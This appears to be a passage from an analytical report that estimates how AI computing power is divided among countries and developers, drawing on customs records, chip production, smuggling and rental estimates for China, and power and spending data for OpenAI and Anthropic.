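Customs forms give the value of a shipment and often its weight or number of items, but not its computing power. To convert value into compute, analysts need to know or assume the chip model and its price. Suppose a country imports $1 billion of AI servers. If they contain GB200s at $50,000 each, including a share of the rack and networking, the shipment has 20,000 chips, or about 50,000 H100e. If they contain H100s at an assumed $40,000 each, including the server, it has 25,000 chips, or 25,000 H100e, about half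 as much compute for the same value.

The shipment date helps identify which chips were shipped, because most buyers purchase whatever Nvidia is selling at the time. An analyst can also use customs values just to calculate each country's share, then multiply those shares by a world total from chip sales. Errors in the chip price then mostly cancel out if every country buys a similar mix of chips.

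China's mix of chips differs from that of other countries. The Taiwanese outlet SUN Media, reporting on the explorer in October 2026, said China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. SUN Media attributes the gap to China's reliance on less powerful chips and to export controls. A method that assumed the same chips everywhere would overstate China's compute by a wide margin.

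Customs records are of little help in counting chips made in China, because those chips may never cross a border. Epoch AI adds them from production data and includes them in its 10% figure. China's share therefore also depends on a second set of estimates, which has its own errors.

### Chips that move on

Chips often pass through several countries. A server maker might ship boards from Taiwan to a plant in Mexico, then ship the finished servers to Texas. Adding up every country's imports would count those chips in both Mexico and the United States. Subtracting re-exports removes the double count if both countries record the trade correctly.

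Two countries' trade records can disagree about where servers went. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The other $3.2 billion of servers would be in Malaysia according to Malaysia's records, but in China according to China's. An analyst who used each country's own import records without correcting for the gap would count those servers twice.

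Gaps like this don't always come from smuggling. Trade statistics often disagree because one country records where goods were made and the other records where they went next, and shipments through a third port such as Hong Kong make this worse. Juniewicz is rightly cautious, since the pattern is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Either way, the effect on the world total is small, though the error for Malaysia could be substantial. At $40,000 per chip, $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 H100s, or about 0.4% of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

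A few companies can account for much of the trade in this region. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research organization C4ADS, examines the ownership of a Southeast Asian company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. That is more than the value of all the servers China recorded buying from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. The estimate for a host country can change noticeably depending on whether such a company keeps its chips, rents them out or sends them on.

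### The American share is rising

According to a SUN Media article, the United States received 78% of the AI compute acquired in the first half of 2026. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but its other figures, 72% and 10%, match Epoch AI's, so the 78% is probably accurate too.

If the 72% covers everything from 2022 to mid-2026, the American share must have been lower before 2026. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives for quarterly additions, companies bought roughly 13 million H100e in the first half of 2026, on top of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The United States would have received 72% of the combined 33 million and 78% of the latest 13 million, which leaves it with about 68% of the first 20 million.

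The drop in the US share from about 75% in older headlines to 72% in newer ones reflects a change of method. The 75% figure covers large systems that someone has publicized, while the 72% figure covers chips in general. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, has a chart from February that shows the United States with about 75% of frontier AI compute and China with 15%. These match the shares in Epoch AI's list of known clusters from May 2025.

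The drop in China's share from 15% to 10% may reflect real change even less, because the 15% is a share of 16-bit performance. Measured in H100e, the cluster data put China at just under 10%, about the same as the customs estimate. The two methods use largely separate evidence, so their agreement is encouraging. But the Federal Reserve treats the cluster list's Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

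The methods disagree more about countries other than the United States and China, which together have about 10% of the compute in the cluster list but about 18% in the customs data. The higher figure is more plausible because a list of large, publicized clusters will miss a cloud company's ordinary data centers in Frankfurt or Tokyo. The chips in those data centers still have to go through customs.

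### Europe, the Gulf and Asia

That remaining 18% came to about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than Google owned. MUFG's chart puts the European Union's share of the world total below 5%. The chart appears to use the cluster data, so the true share could be somewhat higher, but even double that share would be no more than China's. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* describes Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in traditional supercomputing, as marginal in AI clusters.

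Southeast Asia has some very large sites. The DayOne campus at Nusajaya, Malaysia, has between 1% and 2% of the compute running worldwide. A single campus can therefore noticeably change Malaysia's share, and so can an error about whether that campus is running.

More of the Gulf's compute has yet to be built. The Federal Reserve, using Epoch AI's data on planned clusters through 2030, expects the United States to keep its lead but points to large expansions in Asia and the Middle East. Stargate UAE is one of the biggest. Plans are weaker evidence of where chips are than import data, because construction can run late and buyers can send chips elsewhere. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment, though it didn't expect a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz to derail the worldwide expansion.

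Customs records can also reveal growth that few people had noticed. Australia's imports of advanced chips from Taiwan rose so much in early 2026 that they changed the country's trade balance. Murphy (2026), in *Who is importing mountains of AI chips?*, suggests that the buyers may have been hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon, or regional data center companies. The records are good evidence that the hardware reached Australia, but they don't identify the owner.

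### Counting countries with AI cloud regions

Some researchers start from which chips customers can rent in each cloud region. A cloud region is a group of data centers that a cloud company offers under one place name, such as Frankfurt or Mumbai. Providers publish lists of their regions and the chips available in each, so anyone can check them without customs data or satellite images.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu used such lists to survey the regions of large American, Chinese and European cloud companies. They found AI chips for rent in only a little over 30 countries. The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025) similarly uses the public cloud region as its basic unit. Both can help show whether a hospital or university can rent AI chips under its own country's laws, and from which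 foreign company.

A region counts once whether it has 500 chips or 500,000. Suppose one country has a single region with 1,000 old GPUs, and another has three regions with 100,000 new GPUs each. Counting countries treats the two as equal, and counting regions puts the second ahead by three to one. But the second has 300 times as many chips, and the difference in H100e would be even greater because its chips are newer.

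The surveys also leave out compute that companies don't offer to the public, such as the chips Meta keeps for its own use. Even a cloud company's list of regions gives little information about sites with a single large tenant, like Oracle's at Abilene.

Most countries on such a list can have only a little capacity. If 30 countries shared all the compute outside the United States and China equally, each would have had about 120,000 H100e at the end of 2025, less than Google's data center in Omaha. The real distribution is certainly less equal, so many must have much less. The number of countries that use AI is an even weaker guide. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) puts it at nearly 150 but says the United States and China largely control the infrastructure.

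### Compute in a country and compute owned by its companies

A country's share by location can differ a lot from its companies' share by ownership. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the two across the whole AI supply chain. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam shows the reverse, with one position linked to its companies and four on its territory, including a stage of chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

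For AI compute, the available estimates compare as follows:

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Location of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Headquarters of the owner, end of 2025 | at least 78% | just over 5% | at most 17% |

The 78% in the last row is the sum of the five hyperscalers' 71%, CoreWeave's 4% and SpaceXAI's 3%. It is a minimum because some of the smaller owners are also American.

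American companies therefore own a larger share of the world's compute than the United States contains. The difference is at least 6 percentage points, so at least 1.2 million or so H100e of American-owned compute must have been abroad at the end of 2025, and more if any chips in the United States were foreign-owned. If few of the American-owned chips abroad are in China, American companies own at least a third of the compute outside the United States and China. That minimum rises to nearly half using the estimate that 68% of the world's compute was in the United States at the end of 2025.

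This calculation subtracts one uncertain estimate from another, so small errors can change the result a lot. If the United States actually had 75% of the compute, the minimum abroad would fall to 3 percentage points, or about a fifth of the compute outside the United States and China. The calculation is still a useful correction to national totals, because a good part of the compute in Europe or Southeast Asia probably belongs to Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Oracle. The host government can tax or regulate the site without being able to decide whose models run there.

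China's shares differ in the other direction, with about 10% of compute by location but just over 5% by company ownership. The two figures can't describe the same set of chips, and the ownership data exclude smuggled ones.

Nvidia made about $30 billion, or 15% of its 2025 data center revenue, from sovereign AI projects promoted by foreign governments. If Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the 13.3 million H100e sold that year, and sovereign buyers got as much compute per dollar as its other customers, those buyers received around 1.3 million H100e. That is about a tenth of the compute sold worldwide that year, and more than Oracle owned at the end of it.

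The owner of a sovereign AI project may rent its chips to foreigners. Stargate UAE, for example, will add to the Emirates' share by location and by ownership, but OpenAI will use its chips. Counting all sovereign AI revenue as compute for the host country's own researchers and businesses would overstate what they can use.

Location still matters when the owner and user are foreign. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals, and an attacker has to reach the chips. Export rules also depend partly on location. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion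 higher. But its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent if they meet reporting requirements, so Microsoft can send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without the new license, while a Malaysian company needs one for the same chips. The rule also restricts exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of compute remotely to companies headquartered in China, so the customer's nationality can matter even when the chips never enter China.

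## Estimating China's compute

China is the hardest large country to measure. Its developers get compute from legal imports, domestic chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and only the legal imports appear clearly in audited accounts. The most complete public count, ChinaTalk's spring 2026 newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds the four sources up to about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk is confident in that number only to within an order of magnitude.

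### Chips made for the export rules

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips, such as Nvidia's A100, that exceeded its limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which do about as much arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but have slower links. A year later, the United States restricted those chips too, with much stricter limits on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, which it sold in China until April 2025.

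ChinaTalk, mostly using Epoch AI's data, gives these totals for Nvidia's legal sales:

| Chip | Period of sale to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | after October 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The three export-rule models come to about 378,000 H100e, and the A100s bring Nvidia's total to about 441,000. AMD's sales add only about 22,000.

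Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 are the easiest chips in China to count because Nvidia made them only for the Chinese market. Epoch AI can start from Nvidia's revenue from these chips without having to guess who bought them. The A100 estimate is less certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide.

H100e is a poor unit for some of these chips. An H800 counts as a full H100, although its slower links make it worse for training runs that use many chips. Because the H20 has high memory bandwidth, China's H20s could be worth more than six times their H100e value for generating text.

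The next large legal source could be the H200, which counts as one H100e. A licensing change in January 2026 made its sale to China possible again, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) reports a cap of 75,000 chips per customer. If six customers each bought the maximum, they would add 450,000 H100e, nearly as much as China had bought legally since 2020.

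Actual sales may be much smaller. In the spring, ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be held up by regulators. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that by September Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licenses existed, but this is a short news item, not a count of sales.

Large H200 sales would change China's position more than anything Huawei could do soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of three million H200s in 2026, which would exceed ChinaTalk's total for China. It estimates that China could not produce that much compute domestically until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Blackwell clusters have only a 1.5-fold advantage over H200s in training, so a Chinese developer could match an American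 training cluster at about 50% extra cost. For inference, it found near parity in many cases and a Blackwell advantage of at most fivefold. Epoch AI's newer index shows a 25-fold gap between a GB300 and an H100 on agentic work, which suggests that the Institute's estimate understates Blackwell's inference advantage, even allowing for the H200's better memory than the H100's.

### How many chips Huawei makes

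Huawei does not publish its output of Ascend chips, so analysts work it out from the parts that are hardest to get. In 2026 the main one is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI lists each supply of memory Huawei could use and estimates how many chips it would support:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | ordinary Chinese-made memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled Samsung memory, plus some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
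| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

That makes 1.5 million Huawei chips, or 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, in the same year. The Huawei total matches what the company expects to ship, according to The Wall Street Journal, but the match provides limited support because the 950PR figure, half of the total, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The memory estimate shows only that the plan is feasible.

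Huawei's output will grow less in compute than in chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts 2025 production at 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. This is roughly 550,000 H100e, counting a 910C as about 0.76 H100e and the older 910B as a third of an H100e. Output in 2026 would be almost 90% higher in chips but only 60% higher in compute, because the new 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. TSMC made many of the 910C's processor dies, but the 950 depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's dies smaller so that fewer would have defects.

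Outside estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 is worth 2.5 H100e at 8 bits, or about 3.4 if its 4-bit speed counts too, so the estimate for Huawei is between 155,000 and 545,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate is well above that. The 950PRs may explain the difference, since an analyst who assumed that every Ascend needs high-bandwidth memory would leave them out. Without them, Epoch AI's figure falls to about 500,000 H100e.

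The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers. A hundredfold increase from 880,000 H100e would be 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026.

### Output, sales and usable performance

Counting processor dies overstates the number of finished chips Huawei makes, because each 910C needs two dies and a die is useless until a factory packages it with memory. Huawei also keeps chips for its own data centers, so the number it makes can differ from the number it sells.

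SemiAnalysis puts Ascend production for 2024 and 2025 combined at 1.31 million chips, while the Epoch AI data in ChinaTalk's article show about 1.25 million sold. The two figures are close, but they do not confirm each other because Epoch AI builds its Huawei figures from outside analysts' estimates.

In Epoch AI's sales data, Huawei's cumulative sales reached 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, or about 890,000 H100e in total. ChinaTalk had used an earlier figure of 650,000 910Cs from the same series. An increase of 257,000 within a few months would be most of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026, so some of the increase may come from revisions to earlier quarters.

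Epoch AI assumes that every Ascend chip stays with a Chinese customer. This seems safe for now, since Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put its overseas sales on hold.

Huawei's rivals have sold almost as many chips as Huawei but far less compute. ChinaTalk estimates 470,000 chips from Alibaba's T-Head (70,500 H100e), 170,000 from Cambricon (44,000 H100e), 160,000 from Hygon (27,000 H100e) and 200,000 from Baidu's Kunlunxin (26,000 H100e). Five smaller companies add about 37,000 H100e. Together the rivals have sold about 204,000 H100e, compared with Huawei's 701,000. Some of the smaller companies' counts stop in June 2025, so the rivals' total is probably a little low.

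Epoch AI thinks that, on balance, H100e figures overstate what Huawei's chips deliver in practice. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, it describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. However, Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's rack. The 950DT also has about as much memory bandwidth as an H100, so it should do better at generating text than its rating of half an H100e suggests.

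### Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the scale at which these chips are deployed at a single site. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) analyzes satellite images of the campus's three zones. It excludes the northern zone, whose buildings have too few cooling towers for AI servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power, and three of them were running by August 2026.

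Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, which is the reported rate for the surrounding district. On that assumption, the three running buildings draw 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix of chips from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimate that the buildings hold 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, for a total of 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

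Cottier and Bye put this at about 7% of Colossus 2. With Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2, the share falls to 5.5%. Power is less of a constraint than chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

Horinger is nonetheless one of the largest AI data centers in China. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match it, and Epoch AI's November revision put one of them, Wuhu, at just 53,000 H100e. Horinger has about 11% of the 910Cs sold by March, so the rest must be spread over many smaller or undiscovered sites. This is one reason lists of large data centers capture so little of China's compute.

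The study can't confirm Huawei's sales figures, because it uses them to choose the chips. But it suggests that a very large hidden concentration of Ascend chips at Horinger is unlikely, because the buildings could not cool them.

Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Hart reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to put 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data center in Inner Mongolia. At half an H100e each, they would add about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger.

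### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are based on court cases, press reports and trade data, and their ranges are very wide. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 17,500 to 780,000, from the think tank Center for a New American Security. ChinaTalk counts each chip as one H100e because most were probably H100s or H200s.

ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025 gave a median of 312,000 H100e, with an interval of 176,000 to 565,000. The median was 240,000 before news broke of an alleged $2.6 billion scheme involving executives of the server maker Supermicro. That case raised the estimate by 30%, and another could do the same. The two years total 452,000 H100e, about as much as all of China's legal imports.

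Analysts also use mirror trade statistics to look for trade that only one country recorded, since one country's recorded exports to another should roughly match the other's recorded imports. In the Malaysian case that Juniewicz examined, China recorded about six times as much server trade as Malaysia did. If the $3.2 billion gap were all Blackwell hardware at $50,000 per chip, it would represent 64,000 chips, or 160,000 H100e, twice as much compute as the same money would buy in H100s.

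Gaps like this can have innocent explanations, because China records imports by where the goods were made. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, who resells them to China, China will list them as imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia will list them as exports to Singapore. The trade code also covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but these two effects are much too small to explain a sixfold difference.

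Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis find a bigger gap in Taiwan's trade. In *No Red Flags*, they report that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. They accept that such records never match exactly and that ordinary servers account for some of the difference. But the average unit in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade costs $350,000 to $450,000, about the price of a server with eight leading AI chips. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

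The price is good evidence that much of this hardware is for AI, but weaker evidence that the chips are illegal. Average prices jumped in 2026, when H200 sales became possible under license. Licensed H200 servers would also be expensive, and some may have come from the same factories. Whether the price indicates illegal chips depends on how many licensed H200s Chinese customers received.

Nanos and colleagues also say, based partly on private data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure covers whole servers, it equals about 1.0 million H100e if all the chips are H100s, or 1.8 million if they are all B200s, using Epoch AI's power per chip for CoreWeave. If it covers only the chips, the totals are higher. Even the lowest total is more than twice ChinaTalk's median, although SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of an additional year.

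Seizures are too small to settle the question. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports one of its interceptions, of a shipment worth 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian trade records.

### Chips rented abroad

Chips that Chinese companies use but that never enter China are the largest of ChinaTalk's four sources and the one it trusts least. Its simulation gives a median of about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest single input is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia also contribute. ChinaTalk adds a multiplier for unreported deals, which is close to guesswork. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute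 serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

King instead tried to set upper and lower limits on how much compute China rents. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million H100e sold since 2022 and subtracted sales to China, the compute that American frontier developers use, and chips owned by companies that don't rent them out. After further deductions among the smaller owners, about 9 million H100e remained. This is the total available to all renters, and much of it serves customers other than China. Her lower limit of 670,000 H100e comes from deals that journalists have reported, and she thinks the true figure is probably near it.

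ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The delay shouldn't matter much if the whole run takes place in Johor, though it would if the run combined chips in Johor and Beijing. Rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post forecast that China's remote access to compute would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast now looks too high, because in November Washington restricted supplies to data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. In *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore,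 US to curb chip smuggling*, Teoh (2026) quotes bankers as saying that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled.

Chips already running abroad are still there, though. Parekh describes a wider American effort to cut off smuggled chips and overseas rental at the same time, but it is unclear how quickly existing tenants will lose access.

### Adding the parts

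ChinaTalk's ranges give the following totals, in thousands of H100e. They describe China's position around the end of 2025, before any large H200 deliveries:

| Source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395 | 463 | 570 |
| Domestic chips | 560 | 904 | 1,100 |
| Smuggled chips | 194 | 452 | 1,345 |
| **Total in China** | **1,149** | **1,819** | **3,015** |
| Rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 |
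| **Total available to Chinese users** | **1,749** | **2,845** | **4,815** |

ChinaTalk rounds the last row and reports it as a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. But adding up the low ends assumes that every estimate is too high at once, and adding up the high ends assumes that every one is too low. If the four errors are independent, a better 90% interval is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. They may not be fully independent, since a shortage of legal chips gives Chinese companies more reason both to smuggle and to rent.

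Chips that Chinese users rent abroad count towards China's total only when compute is measured by who uses it, because a measure based on location counts them under Malaysia, the United States or whichever other country they are in.

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached the same 2.8 million by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. It starts with 237,000 H100e running inference around the clock. Dividing by 55%, the assumed share of inference chips that are busy at any moment, gives 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives about 558,000. Dividing that by 20%, the assumed share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at any moment, gives 2.8 million.

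That last step counts idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle inference chips and training chips that are unused for eight months of the year. The compute in use is the original 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives only 1.4 million H100e, and using the article's range of 10% to 30% gives between 0.9 and 2.7 million. The match between the two articles is therefore mostly luck, as ChinaTalk suspected it might be.

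### Why Epoch AI's figure is 5%

The table accounts for most of the difference between ChinaTalk's total and the share of just over 5% that Epoch AI gave Chinese companies in April 2026. Legal imports and Huawei's chips come to about 1.16 million H100e, or just under 6% of the world's stock. Chips from Huawei's rivals, which Epoch AI's sales data leave out, bring the total to 1.37 million. Smuggled chips bring it to 1.82 million, or about 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI later found from customs records. Including rented chips, Chinese users have access to about 14% of the world's stock.

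The 5% figure is a reasonable estimate of official ownership, but a poor estimate of the compute Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI made the same point when it published the figure, and added that smuggling was unlikely to close the gap with the American hyperscalers. Even the high estimate for all compute in China, 3 million H100e, is less than Microsoft owned.

Chinese sources measure compute in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. China Daily reports that IDC put China's "intelligent computing" at 725 exaflops in 2024 and expected 1,037 in 2025. A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a government speech with a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025.

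IDC counts 16-bit operations, so its forecast is equivalent to about 1.05 million H100s. If the official figure also counts 16-bit operations, it is equivalent to 1.6 million, which is between the table's central totals for chips in China excluding smuggled chips (1.37 million) and including them (1.82 million). If it counts 8-bit operations, it is equivalent to 0.8 million. The 16-bit reading fits the other evidence better, but the official total may also include older chips and machines that Epoch AI would not count. IDC's lower number was a forecast from early 2025, so it may have been too low.

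According to Hart, China's government is aiming for 9,800 exaflops by 2030. That requires growth of about 44% a year from 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. The world's stock grew almost threefold in 2025, so China could hit its target and still lose much of its share of the world's compute.

### How far ahead the United States is

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the United States' advantage over China in AI compute at 9 to 1. King expects China to own less than 5% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. Both could be right, because the ratio depends heavily on which Chinese compute is counted.

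At the end of 2025, American companies owned at least 78% of the world's AI compute, about 14 times the official Chinese holdings. By location, the American share of chips acquired since 2022 is only about 7 times China's. The ratio by use is lower still. It would be about 5 to 1 if American companies supplied the whole million H100e that Chinese customers use abroad and kept the rest of their compute for American users. They also rent to customers in Europe and elsewhere, so the actual ratio was probably somewhat lower.

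New production is far more lopsided. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia will produce 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, and that excludes Google's and Amazon's chips. If the world's stock reaches about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, China would need about 4.8 million within its borders to keep a 9% share. The 1.8 million it had at the end of 2025 and Huawei's new chips add up to only 2.7 million, so Huawei's rivals, licensed H200s and smuggling would have to supply another 2.1 million that year.

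## Estimating how much each AI developer uses

Ownership data can't show which developers can train and run the largest models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and the labs inside Google and Meta get only part of what their parent companies own.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates use directly. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) and SpaceXAI, but no Chinese developers. "Use" here means the capacity available to a developer for research, training and inference, including idle chips. The evidence is good for OpenAI and SpaceXAI and weaker for Anthropic. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab are partly guesswork.

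### OpenAI's power

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its fleet's power capacity over several years. Its figure for the end of 2025 is 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this to H100e. The conversion depends on what the power figure covers and which chips the power runs.

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other building loads, in which case IT power would be only 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts. One reason to favor the first reading is that technology companies usually quote IT power, but not always, since the 1.2 gigawatts advertised for OpenAI's flagship site at Abilene includes cooling. The other reason is that the second reading gives just over a million H100e, which the researchers find surprisingly low. That argument relies on an expectation about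 the answer, so it needs support from other evidence.

The simulation also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way, and for OpenAI's own figure being somewhat wrong.

The next step is to work out the chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling outside China, after a lag of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell, which gives:

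(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) watts ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

At that density, 1,900 megawatts would run 1.8 million H100e. The full simulation gives a median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The median may be slightly lower because the simulation includes A100s, which do much less arithmetic per watt.

The installation lag matters because it determines how many of the new chips were Blackwells. OpenAI added about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025 to a fleet of around 384,000 H100e. The total would have been about 1.3 million H100e if all the new chips were Hoppers, and almost 2 million if they were all Blackwells. The actual total must be between these two figures, but they span most of the published interval.

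### OpenAI's cloud bill

Compute can also be estimated from rent:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because its fleet grew throughout 2025, its annual rate of spending at the end of December was higher than the total for the year. If spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.4 a year, that rate was about $24.5 billion.

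Epoch AI's spending model gives a median of 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Assuming steady growth, that median implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour, which is plausible because SemiAnalysis found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals in August 2025. Dividing total annual spending by that price, without adjusting for growth, would give only 1.1 million H100e.

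The power and spending estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%. This is partly luck, because for the end of 2024 the spending model gives 506,000 H100e and the power model gives 384,000. The spending estimate still helps show whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling or covers only IT equipment. If it included cooling, the power estimate would be just over a million H100e, which is probably below even the low end of the spending interval, so the figure more likely covers only IT equipment.

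Nvidia's annual report also mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" whose cloud purchases brought Nvidia a meaningful amount of revenue. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Its estimated 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which fits the description but is only a weak check on the estimate.

### Anthropic, from a rival's memo

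Anthropic published no power figure for 2025, so the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year. OpenAI had a motive to understate that number. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), OpenAI was presenting compute to investors in April as its advantage over Anthropic. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

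Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs, so Nvidia's sales mix doesn't represent Anthropic's fleet. The researchers assume that Trainium2 uses about 52% of the fleet's power and provides 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the other chips. This gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Trainium2's share of the power is uncertain, but raising it from 20% to 80% only lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

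Amazon's sites provide a check on the memo's figure that doesn't depend on OpenAI. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably its only large user. A site in Mississippi had about another 200,000 H100e, which probably also served Anthropic. Together the two sites would draw about 0.9 gigawatts, nearly two-thirds of the memo's figure, and Anthropic also had Nvidia chips and TPUs.

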